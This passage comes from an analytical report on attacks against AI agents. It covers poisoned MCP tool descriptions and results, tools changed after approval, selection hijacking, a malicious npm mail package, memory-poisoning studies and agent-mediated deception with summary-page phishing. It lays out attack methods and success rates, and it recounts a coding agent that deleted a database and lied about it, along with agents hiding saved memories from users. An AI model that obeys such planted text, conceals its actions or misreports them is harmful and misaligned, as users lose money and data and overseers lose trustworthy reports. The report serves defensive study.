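The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, mostly because it does not allow two tools to have the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. AG2's was 4.6%, because its software rarely completed the outgoing call even when the model had issued it. None of the frameworks checked the content of tool descriptions.

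Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on a server's text unchanged. Microsoft answered that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. That is reasonable for a company connecting its own server, but it doesn't help a user who finds one in a public marketplace.

### False results from a tool

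When an agent calls a tool, the tool's supplier controls the result. The result can contain an instruction, which works much like one in a poisoned email, or an ordinary-looking falsehood. For example, if the user had connected a fare-comparison tool and its server gave MetroHail's fare as $30, the agent would make the same bad recommendation as before. This time it would be misinformed rather than compromised, because it would have followed only the user's instructions.

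MCP lets a server declare the format of its results, and apps should check that the results match. This check catches a missing fare or a word where a number should be, but not a wrong fare in the correct format, such as $30 instead of $20.

Instructions in tool results and in tool descriptions need separate tests, because a model that resists one kind of attack may still fall for the other. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for instructions in tool results, and moved them into descriptions. Against the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning on, these texts worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that a result has more influence because it is the latest thing in the context when the model decides what to do. A description sits among many others, and it is not obvious when a bare command in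 it applies.

A legitimate tool can also return poisoned material, for example when a search tool fetches an attacker's web page. The protocol's official blog describes a label that suppliers can attach to tools that reach outside sources, and advises treating anything external as possibly untrusted (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But suppliers fill in the label themselves, so a malicious one can mislabel its tool.

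Some apps let users open the raw result of a tool call. In the fare-comparison case, they would see a plausible price and no sign of tampering. They could discover the lie only by checking a source the supplier doesn't control, such as MetroHail's own app.

### Tools that change after approval

A user might read QuickRide's description carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it. A week later, QuickRide could add the instruction about MetroHail's fare. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Willison describes a tool that looks safe on the first day but has quietly redirected the user's access keys to an attacker by the seventh.

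MCP allows such changes so that suppliers can, for example, add a feature or fix a mistake. The notice of a change offers little protection, since the attacker's own server would have to send it. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks compared a new description with the old one. The frameworks also fetched the tool list at most once per session, so a changed description would usually take effect when the user next started a session, perhaps long after approving the tool.

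The researchers reported this to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, who rejected the report and said that the app should protect users by reviewing tool calls. Such a review could stop an agent from sending a password file to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the ride-price attack, because every call in that attack is correct.

The tool's description was honest when the user approved it. To notice the later change, they would have had to reopen the description and remember what it used to contain. Software can detect the change more reliably by pinning the approved version, that is, storing a fingerprint of it and checking later versions against that fingerprint.

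### Descriptions written to beat rivals

An attacker may simply want the agent to choose their tool. Being chosen can bring in paying customers and gives the attacker a chance to return false results or collect the user's data.

An agent with a large library of tools usually can't fit every tool's description into its context. A search program first finds the few descriptions that best match the task, and the model then picks a tool from those. For an attack to work, the search has to return the malicious tool and the model has to pick it. A document planted in a searchable collection faces the same two steps.

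Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker that targets both the search for tools and the model's choice among them, with a separate part of the malicious description written for each. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as questions about the weather, but can't see the model, the search program, the rival tools or the user's exact words, so the attacker develops the description on a stand-in system and relies on it working on the real one.

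The attack usually worked when Shi and colleagues tested it on eight models and four search programs. On the MetaTool task set, the search always returned the malicious tool. A description developed with a Llama model then made GPT-4o choose the tool 96.43% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which covers tools that web pages offer to agents, found that newer models are only somewhat better. In one test of persuasive descriptions, two older models called the malicious tool 74% of the time on average, compared with 59% for three newer ones. The change differed widely by developer. The rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4. Attacks on the way pages register their tools still worked 94% to 100% of the time on the newer models.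 These attacks don't depend on wording, so better judgment about wording can't help much against them.

A user may see the name of the chosen tool, but typically not which tools the agent rejected or why. The result may also be good. Every supplier wants an appealing description, and advertising is hard to distinguish from an attack when the reader is a model. A claim to be the fastest service is ordinary marketing, even if it's exaggerated, but an instruction to ignore all other services is an attempt to take over the user's decision.

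### Harmful code in an add-on

In September 2025, a malicious tool turned up in real use. Someone had published postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages, and presented it as a way for agents to send mail through Postmark, which sends email for other businesses. Postmark said in its *Security Alert* that it had nothing to do with the package. The impostor released 15 versions to build trust, then added code in version 1.0.16 that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside server.

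Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, traced it to a single added line. The agent had no way to notice the change, because when it called the mail tool, the mail went out and the tool reported success. The agent then truthfully told its user that the email had been sent, but didn't mention the copy that went to a stranger. No malicious instruction reached the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have behaved the same way.

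The user could have seen the extra recipient in the mail logs, and a programmer could have found it in the code. Neither the tool's description nor the agent's reply would have revealed it. The attacker changed only the code after approval, so comparing the old and new descriptions would not have helped.

It is unclear how much harm the package did. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using it and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Both figures rest on a guess that a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm.

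Accounts of the timing conflict as well. Koi wrote of a tool that could be legitimate for months before turning malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the attacker needed only two days to build trust. A public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September and confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed could go on forwarding mail until their owners removed them.

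Nobody has a reliable count of malicious tools in circulation. Huang and colleagues cite a scan of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Some of those may be false alarms. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions, often because they named another tool for a legitimate reason. Scanning descriptions can also miss malicious tools, as it would have missed postmark-mcp.

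## Poisoned memory: what the agent stores and later trusts

Uninstalling a malicious tool stops its supplier from adding text to the context, but anything the agent saved while using the tool stays in its memory. A poisoned web page can have the same lasting effect. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security company Forcepoint demonstrated this with a travel assistant. The assistant opened a page that looked like an ordinary travel advisory but contained text hidden from human readers. The browser tool passed on all the text, and the assistant saved the hidden part as a useful fact. When someone later asked for travel advice, the assistant retrieved it and recommended a fake provider.

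In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to write false content into its memory. The agent retrieves that content in a later task, and it changes what the agent does. These attacks often combine an instruction with a false fact. The instruction, placed on a web page, makes the agent save a note that contains only the false fact, so someone who later inspects the memory will find the fact but not the instruction.

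### Four stages and their product

The attack fails if any one stage fails, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(survives, given written) × P(retrieved, given survival) × P(used, given retrieval)

Assume, for illustration, that the agent saves the false note 90% of the time and that 80% of saved notes survive later summarising and tidying. Assume also that a later task brings up a surviving note 20% of the time, and that the agent acts on it in half of those cases. Then

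0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.072

A study that measured only whether the note was written to memory would report a 90% success rate for an attack that changes about 7% of later tasks. Most of the gap comes from later tasks in which the agent doesn't retrieve the note. If every later task were on the note's subject and the retrieval rate rose to 90%, the attack would change about 32% of them.

The 7% is the chance that the attack changes a single later task, but a note can stay in memory for many tasks. With the same numbers, a surviving note has a 10% chance of changing each task. Over 20 tasks, the chance that the attack changes at least one is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 63%. This assumes that the tasks are independent, which is too simple, because a note about Lisbon hotels may never come up again for someone who stops travelling. But a low rate per task can add up over a year of use.

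Published rates usually cover only some of the stages. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that some memory systems select and rewrite information before saving it, a step that earlier attack studies tended to skip. Other tests make one stage easy. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the first request tells the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it finds, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it to save anything. Studies also tend to inspect the memory soon after the poisoned session, so they don't show whether a note would last for months.

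### What persistence adds

Ordinary indirect prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context. A saved note needs one success, after which the attacker can take down the web page and do nothing more. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t is the memory after session *t*, τ_t is the record of that session, and U is whatever process updates the memory. In the second equation, x_t is the user's request and c_t is the material that the retrieval process ρ adds to the context. An attacker who corrupts one tool result in session 5 changes τ_5 and therefore M_5, so the false content can appear in c_6. If the agent relies on that content in session 6, it may save the content again, perhaps in different words. Deleting the original entry would not remove that copy. *MemoryDojo* therefore treats the survival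 of the original entry and its spread through new entries as separate outcomes.

An agent can take in an attacker's content during one request and act on it during a later, unrelated one. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 474 cases, each run in four ways. One was an immediate attack, and in the other three the attacker's content carried over to a later request through the conversation history, the memory or a saved procedure. Models that mostly resisted the immediate attack could still fall for the delayed ones, and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than half the time under each of three attack strategies. These rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers dropped tasks that the agent couldn't complete even when the user gave the harmful instruction directly.

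Delay also makes the attack hard to detect. The later request and any outside content the agent reads while carrying it out are harmless, so a filter that inspects only these finds nothing wrong. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any check confined to a single turn, since the attacker has finished planting the memory before the harm begins.

Finally, a stored note may give no sign that a stranger wrote it. *MemSecBench* (2026) traced what happened to false rules that agents had saved. OpenClaw added one to its memory file as a standing rule, labelled Rule 6. During a later maintenance request, a memory search returned the rule, and the agent applied it as part of its normal procedure for sharing information. In another case, the memory program Mem0 stored a rule in a database for Hermes, a second personal agent. The rule was not to ask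 for confirmation again, and Hermes cited its row number when later applying it. That citation would probably reassure a user who saw it, because it points to the agent's own records.

### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

Early research on memory poisoning often assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and read its answers.

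The agents in this study save past questions with the reasoning used to answer them. When an agent receives a new question, it retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples. The attacker asks questions about patient A with added text that leads the agent to look up patient B instead, then repeats the questions while gradually removing the added text. Eventually the memory holds innocent-looking questions about patient A paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. A clinician who later asks for patient A's prescription may get patient B's.

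Dong and colleagues tested this attack on agents for online shopping, health records and general-knowledge questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record worked, and the attack then produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time.

The attack needs a memory that all users share. Dong and colleagues argue that this design is common and that an attacker could hijack the victim's account if memory isn't shared, but hijacking an account is much harder than asking a question. Their agents also decide whether to keep a record based on feedback from the user who asked the question, who in this case is the attacker and has every reason to approve it.

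*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a January study of health-record agents, criticized earlier work for testing with very little initial memory, few attack queries and fixed retrieval settings. The attack became much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records. Like planted documents, poisoned records have to compete with genuine ones on the same subject. *MEMSAD* (2026) found the same effect in a memory of 1,000 entries, which diluted MINJA 4.6-fold.

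MINJA's high rates therefore apply mainly to an agent with a nearly empty memory. Every agent starts out that way, so this attack is probably most dangerous in the first weeks of a deployment. A large memory is no defence against an attacker who can also control the victim's question. In the *MEMSAD* test, an older attack that relies on a trigger phrase in the question got its record retrieved every time.

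### How the agent's design affects the risk

An agent with a private memory can still save something harmful from a document or email. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four ways agents write to memory. An agent may save something because a text tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep anything that seems important. It may also save a summary, a step called compaction, when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure.

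Dash and colleagues also listed nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, including its inability to tell reliably where a piece of text came from. Two are in the prompts, such as a vague instruction to save relevant information. The other five are in the surrounding software, which typically doesn't check what the model selects to save before storing it.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. The researchers first checked whether the false content had reached the agent's memory. If it had, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent acted on it. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table's "Both" columns show the product of the two rates, which is the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour.

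| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on, if written | OpenClaw: Both | Hermes: written | Hermes: acted on, if written | Hermes: Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Order that takes effect after a routine reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
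| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Fake record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

Averaged over the classes, OpenClaw saved the false content in about a third of cases, but only about 5% of attempts changed what it did later. For Hermes, about 43% of attempts changed later behavior. The rate at which an agent saves false content can be a misleading guide to how often attacks succeed. In the first two rows for OpenClaw, the order that waits for a reply got into memory nearly four times as often as the direct order, but the two changed later behavior at almost the same rate.

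The model was the same, so the difference must come from the agents' software and prompts. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. Dash and colleagues say that OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, reports that OpenClaw automatically loads a plain text file of long-term facts and preferences in private sessions. The daily logs are also plain text files, but the agent has to read or search them. The effect of a false note may therefore depend heavily on which file it is saved in.

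MPBench tested only one fairly old model, so its exact rates won't carry over to current products. In many cases, it also put the attacker's text directly into the prompt, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. A real email would probably be labelled less clearly. The gap between the two agents is more informative than either rate, and it suggests that the features that make an agent's memory useful also make it easier to poison.

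### False memories about the user

An assistant's notes about its user are an attractive target because the assistant is supposed to act on them. In *Hidden in Memory* by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), an attacker plants text in a document that the user gives to the assistant, to make it save a fabricated memory. The memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand of drink or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory does nothing until a later conversation brings it up.

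They used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or the assistant's manner. In the other 200, it was meant to change an action, such as where the agent sends a file. They tested the later stages separately, with similar numbers of planted memories for each model, so that even models that rarely saved the memory would provide enough data. The table gives the results for memories meant to change an action. The first column shows results when the model manages its own memory.

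| Model | Written | Retrieved, related request | Used once retrieved, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Used once retrieved, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
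| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |

The paper's best-known result is that poisoned memories caused the intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. That range covers only related requests, and only cases where the assistant had already saved and retrieved the memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the rates for saving, retrieving and using the memory, success for related requests ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across the models. Sonnet 4.6 almost certainly had the lowest rate, since multiplying its three rates gives about 4%. For unrelated requests, no model exceeded 5%.

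Nearly all of Sonnet 4.6's protection came from the writing stage. Once a false memory was in its context and relevant to the task, it acted on the memory more than half the time. It also resisted false preferences and beliefs much less, saving them 64.2% of the time. For these milder memories, combined success on related requests ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across the models.

Pulipaka and colleagues found low rates for unrelated requests, while delayed attacks often succeeded in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, but the two studies mean different things by "unrelated". In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, the later request could be unrelated to the original task, but the researchers wrote it to activate the planted content, for instance by requiring a tool that the content mentioned. Pulipaka and colleagues used requests unrelated to the false memory itself. An attacker who wants a note to affect what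 the agent does therefore has to guess what the user will ask for, though this is easy for requests like sending an email.

The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved almost every false preference in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer in those modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's save rate for memories meant to change an action fell from 91.5% to 46.5%.

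The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the result shows that the attack can work on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

### One email that the user never hears about

A false memory is less useful to an attacker if the agent tells the user about saving it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply gave no sign of this, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a new session.

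The attacker could send only one email, which arrived among ordinary ones, and got no feedback. Zhang and colleagues trained a model called MemGhost to write these emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent, and tested it on 56 false memories it hadn't seen in training. In some runs, the user asked the agent to check the mail. In others, the agent checked it in the background on a schedule and might not message the user at all. For three of the models, the researchers also tried asking the agent to report what it had checked and done.

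| Model | Background check | User asks for a mail check | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of the cases in the middle column, but its rate there is low because its long replies usually revealed what it had done. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training agents to work quietly and reply briefly, as developers do and most users prefer, makes these attacks harder to notice.

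Asking the agent to account for its actions mostly exposed the attack rather than preventing it. When asked, Sonnet 4.5 still saved the false memory in 94.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 saved it in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6% without the question, and rarely hid it in its replies. The user would still have to read the reply, recognise the problem and delete the note. A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack, so the study doesn't show how many people would notice. Users also can't ask about a background check if they don't know it is happening.

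The choice of test cases favoured the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 false memories by putting each one directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. If the attack had failed on all the discarded ones, its 87.5% success rate on GPT-5.4 would have been about 47% across all 200. But a real attacker could do the same screening on their own copy of the agent, so 87.5% is a reasonable estimate unless the attacker skips this step, in which case it is too high.

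OpenClaw's result here is far above its roughly 5% in MPBench. The models differed, and MPBench did not screen its false memories in this way. The emails probably matter too, because MemGhost's training rewarded it for getting notes into files that the agent loads in every session, which would remove most of the uncertainty about retrieval. The low MPBench figure is therefore not a reliable measure of what a determined attacker could achieve.

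### Effects that appear late

Most of these studies test one later session. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary instead followed agents through 2,614 simulated multi-step attack sequences. The Regina researcher described the work in an article on Stuff, a technology site. The sequences covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (in which the content stays inactive until a certain cue appears) and slow drift.

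Some of the attacks looked like normal behaviour for most of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass checks that judged each step separately, then take effect later. An agent's behaviour could also become more worrying, then less so, before the attack took effect. A tester who stopped while the behaviour looked less worrying would have wrongly concluded that the agent had recovered. The article supports testing over longer periods, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often delayed attacks work.

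*The Show-Up Attack* (2026) includes a single run that shows such a delay. A supervising agent running Qwen3.8-Flash assigned 100 tasks to other agents, and the attack tried to make it include an agent that had no authority to take part. The supervisor received nine malicious messages, the last at task 63, when the rolling average of the attack success rate was around 20% to 30%. The rate kept rising after the messages stopped, reached about 67% near task 80, and then fell, though not to zero, as harmless material built up in memory.

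A rolling average lags behind events, so it may exaggerate the delay, and one run can't establish a pattern. But the later fall is consistent with MINJA's dilution in a large memory. In both cases, legitimate records seem to have weakened the poison without removing it.

### A memory that someone else can edit

A note can also point to something outside the agent's memory. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent's memory held a link to an online document that the agent treated as its "constitution", a set of rules to follow in later sessions. The document was in effect part of the agent's memory, and someone other than the agent's owner could edit it.

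This arrangement makes two of the four stages easier for the attacker. The attacker only needs to get a link to a harmless document written into the agent's own files, rather than the harmful content itself. Survival is also easier, because tidying the memory would affect only the link. The attacker can wait until the agent relies on the document and then add whatever rule is useful at the time.

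The case resembles a tool that changes after approval. A user who inspected the memory file would see the same link before and after the document was edited. Storing a fingerprint of the file wouldn't help, because the file itself wouldn't change. The user would have to open the linked document, compare it with an earlier version and find out who had permission to edit it.

### From one user or agent to another

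A false note in a private memory affects one user, but a false note in a shared memory can reach every person or agent that uses it. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated this with ElizaOS, software for building agents that can post on social media and move cryptocurrency. D'Oleire Uquillas describes the attack in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*. One user sends the agent a message containing a fake system instruction about where to send funds, and the agent saves it. Days later, a different user requests an ordinary transfer, perhaps on another platform, and the agent sends the money to the attacker.

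The Princeton team tested four models on more than 150 tasks, and even the strongest followed poisoned memories more than half the time. Requiring the user to confirm each transfer didn't help much, because the agent filled in the attacker's address by default when it asked for permission. The victim had never communicated with the attacker and had no reason to suspect the address.

Researchers at Cisco found a method, called MemoryTrap, for compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. In *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, a Help Net Security interview, Cisco's Idan Habler explains that the attacker's influence reached both the persistent memory and other files that the agent treats as trusted instructions, so it could affect later sessions. By the time of the interview, Cisco had disclosed the method and a fix was in place.

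Habler explains that a poisoned note can spread because agents constantly share context. After an agent saves the note in one session, the software may load it into another user's session or pass it to a subagent, an agent that handles part of a larger job. The receiving agent trusts the source and may use the note in its own work. Habler calls this "trust laundering". Each transfer makes the origin harder to trace, because the last agent can see that the note came from another agent but not that it was first taken from a stranger's file.

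The interview gives no figures for how far a note spread in practice, so it is better evidence that spreading is possible than that it is common. How far a note could spread depends mainly on how the operator organises memory. A common memory lets agents learn from each other, but it also gives an attacker a way to reach them all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that private memory limits the scale of an attack, while a shared store or a program that writes summaries for a whole fleet could affect many agents at once.

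### Use outside the laboratory

Criminals do not yet seem to use memory poisoning widely. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* by O'Flaherty (2026), published in November, a head of threat intelligence said that mainly researchers were still demonstrating it. The clearest use outside research is commercial. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memory.

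The lack of known criminal cases is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for phishing, where the victim often still has the message. Someone whose agent acts on a false note may have only an ordinary request, a plausible answer and a memory entry that looks like the agent's own work, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Criminals also have easier options for now, including ordinary prompt injection, which works immediately and doesn't depend on what the user asks later.

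## When the agent deceives its own user

An attack on an agent can do harm without misleading anyone. If an injected instruction makes an agent send money to a stranger and the agent accurately reports the transfer, the user loses the money but knows about it. Many of the attacks described so far also leave the user with a false belief, such as that nothing in the inbox is urgent.

Li and colleagues introduced the name "agent-mediated deception" for this in February 2026. They describe two stages: the attacker corrupts the agent's data, tools or memory, and the agent then misleads the person who gave it the task. Three conditions make the idea more precise:

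1. An outsider has corrupted something the agent relies on.
2. What the agent says or leaves out leads the user to a false belief, or to a choice the attacker wants.
3. The user takes the agent to be working for them.

The second condition includes choices because an agent can steer someone without saying anything false. If it finds five suitable hotels and mentions only the attacker's, every sentence in its reply may be true. Leaving something out counts only when the user relies on the agent to mention it, as they would when asking for a summary of their inbox.

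The third condition affects how carefully the user checks. According to Li and colleagues, people ask whether an unexpected message is safe, but when they have delegated a task, they ask whether it is done.

### Close cases

Several other things look like agent-mediated deception but fail at least one condition.

| Case | Did an outsider corrupt a source? | Does the agent mislead its user? | Does the user think the agent works for them? |
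|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email written with AI | No | The victim has no agent | No |
| Honest error by the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theft that the agent doesn't hide | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steering built in by the operator | No | Often | Yes |
| Model that misleads for ends of its own | No | Yes | Yes |

Phishing is harder to classify when the victim talks to the AI than when the AI only writes the email. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that attackers used ChatGPT's Custom GPT feature to publish a bot called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. The bot sent people to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a Windows command that could install malware. The victims trusted the bot because it looked like an official OpenAI product. But the attackers had built the bot themselves rather than corrupting an existing agent, so the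 attack was closer to putting a fake website on a respectable domain.

An accidental error can do as much harm as an attack. If an agent adds $10 to MetroHail's fare, the user sees the same answer and it costs them the same amount whether the agent misread the fare or followed QuickRide's instruction. The difference shows up only over many rides, because misreadings should favour each company about equally often, while errors caused by an attacker will keep favouring the attacker.

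Theft is the most disputed case. In one of Li and colleagues' main examples, a malicious email hijacks a mail agent, which steals information and then deletes the evidence. Under the three conditions, the deletion makes this a deception because it leaves the user thinking that nothing happened. Li and colleagues seem to want a wider category, since they write that the critical failure with an agent is the harmful action, not the user's incorrect belief. But an agent can steal without deceiving its user. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, agents often failed to hide a harmful action. Theft and deception also need different remedies. Blocking outgoing mail can stop a theft that the user never notices, but it doesn't stop an agent from giving the user a false fare.

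The mail-copying package postmark-mcp is a borderline case of deception, because its users assumed that nobody else had received their mail. It is probably best described as theft, since the attacker wanted the mail itself and the users' assumption only helped the theft continue.

The last two rows of the table describe cases with no outside attacker. An operator that makes its agent favour a sponsor may mislead users badly, but the agent is working as its operator intended. A model can also mislead people without being told to. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recounts how a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a maintenance task it had made up. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then hid the deletion and lied about it. A user would find this just as misleading as an attack, but cleaning up the agent's documents, tools and memory wouldn't prevent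 this kind of deception.

### Who deceives when the agent only passes on a falsehood

Deceiving someone usually means misleading them on purpose. An agent that accurately repeats a false fare from a comparison tool isn't trying to mislead its user. The deceiver is whoever supplied the false fare, and the agent passes it on like a clerk who reads out a forged letter in good faith.

The ride-price attack is a harder case, because the agent has MetroHail's true fare in its context and reports a different one. Whether a language model can intend to mislead is an open question, but the three conditions don't depend on the answer, because they concern what the attacker did, what the user came to believe and whom the user thought the agent was serving. Li and colleagues similarly describe the agent as the attack's first victim and then a weapon against the user.

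The distinction still matters to investigators, because the agent's records can expose the ride-price attack but not a false fare that the agent passed on unchanged.

It also affects which cases the category covers. Li and colleagues write about compromised agents, so their term strictly excludes the applicant's fake accounting licence, which only misinforms the agent, but the case meets the three conditions. Including such cases seems reasonable, despite the objection that this makes the category too broad because the recruiter might have believed the same lie on reading the résumé. A recruiter who reads the résumé sees the claim and can question it. A recruiter who gets a ranked list of ten names may never see it, and the ranking makes it look as though someone has already assessed the applicant. The agent does contribute less to the deception in these cases than one that follows an attacker's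 orders.

### What the user sees

In a skewed comparison, such as the one between the two ride companies, the agent weighs the options sensibly but gets one of the inputs wrong, whereas other bad recommendations can be cruder. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers planted text in a PDF and in a snippet on the code-sharing site GitHub. They got a browser agent to recommend a nonexistent company that supposedly cuts the cost of training AI by a factor of 100, and to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Most users would notice the mistake about Gagarin, but an unfamiliar company with an impressive product is much harder to dismiss. The planted text also included an instruction to display something harmless when summarising, so users could not have relied on a summary to check the document.

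A false alert appears in the assistant's own window and gives the user something new to worry about, such as a login from a strange device, instead of answering their question. The user may then act on the alert without returning to the original task.

An agent can also ask for approval while misdescribing what it is about to do. This is especially damaging because the approval step exists to let the user stop a harmful action. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack called WebPromptTrap on BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. An ordinary-looking article contained hidden instructions, and the AI summary misled users into approving an authorisation step. The developers fixed the problem in version 0.32.0.

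A vague request can also mislead the user. The security company Adversa AI documented a technique called TrustFall, in which a developer opens an attacker's code folder in an AI coding tool. The tool asks whether they trust the folder, and answering yes starts the attacker's program with all of the developer's privileges. The developer is badly mistaken about what they have agreed to, but the cause is a poorly designed prompt rather than a compromised agent, because the tool's maker wrote the question and the attacker didn't change it.

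Omission is probably the hardest form of deception to notice, because nothing in the agent's report looks wrong. If an inbox summary leaves out a message about a critical deadline, the user would have to read the inbox themselves to find the omission, which is the work they gave the agent to avoid.

### A security alert inside a ChatGPT summary

The security company Permiso demonstrated a false alert in detail in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. The researchers added instructions to a GitHub page that otherwise looked like a normal project description. They then opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT produced a genuine summary, followed by a false notice that someone had added a new device to the account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen.

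The attack meets all three conditions, although summarising one page is barely an agent's task. The researchers had corrupted the page, the notice was false, and the user had asked ChatGPT for help. The genuine summary probably made the notice more convincing, because it showed that ChatGPT had done what the user wanted.

The attack depended on the interface as well as the model. The model followed the planted instructions, and ChatGPT's website displayed the link as clickable, with no label to show that it came from the page. Permiso stresses that this is not a flaw in Firefox, which only passed the page's content along. The researchers got the same behaviour from a page about Kosovo that they hosted themselves, so it wasn't specific to GitHub.

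In another version, the notice contained a QR code. A user who scanned it would open the attacker's site on their phone, where the computer's link previews, blocklists and password manager would not apply. ChatGPT's website also automatically loaded images from the attacker's server, which leaked the user's IP address, browser details and the time of the summary without needing to deceive the user.

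Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, with screenshots and clearer steps. The disclosure programme first classed this report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an issue someone had already reported. Permiso followed up on 7 May to explain the wider impact and published its findings three weeks later.

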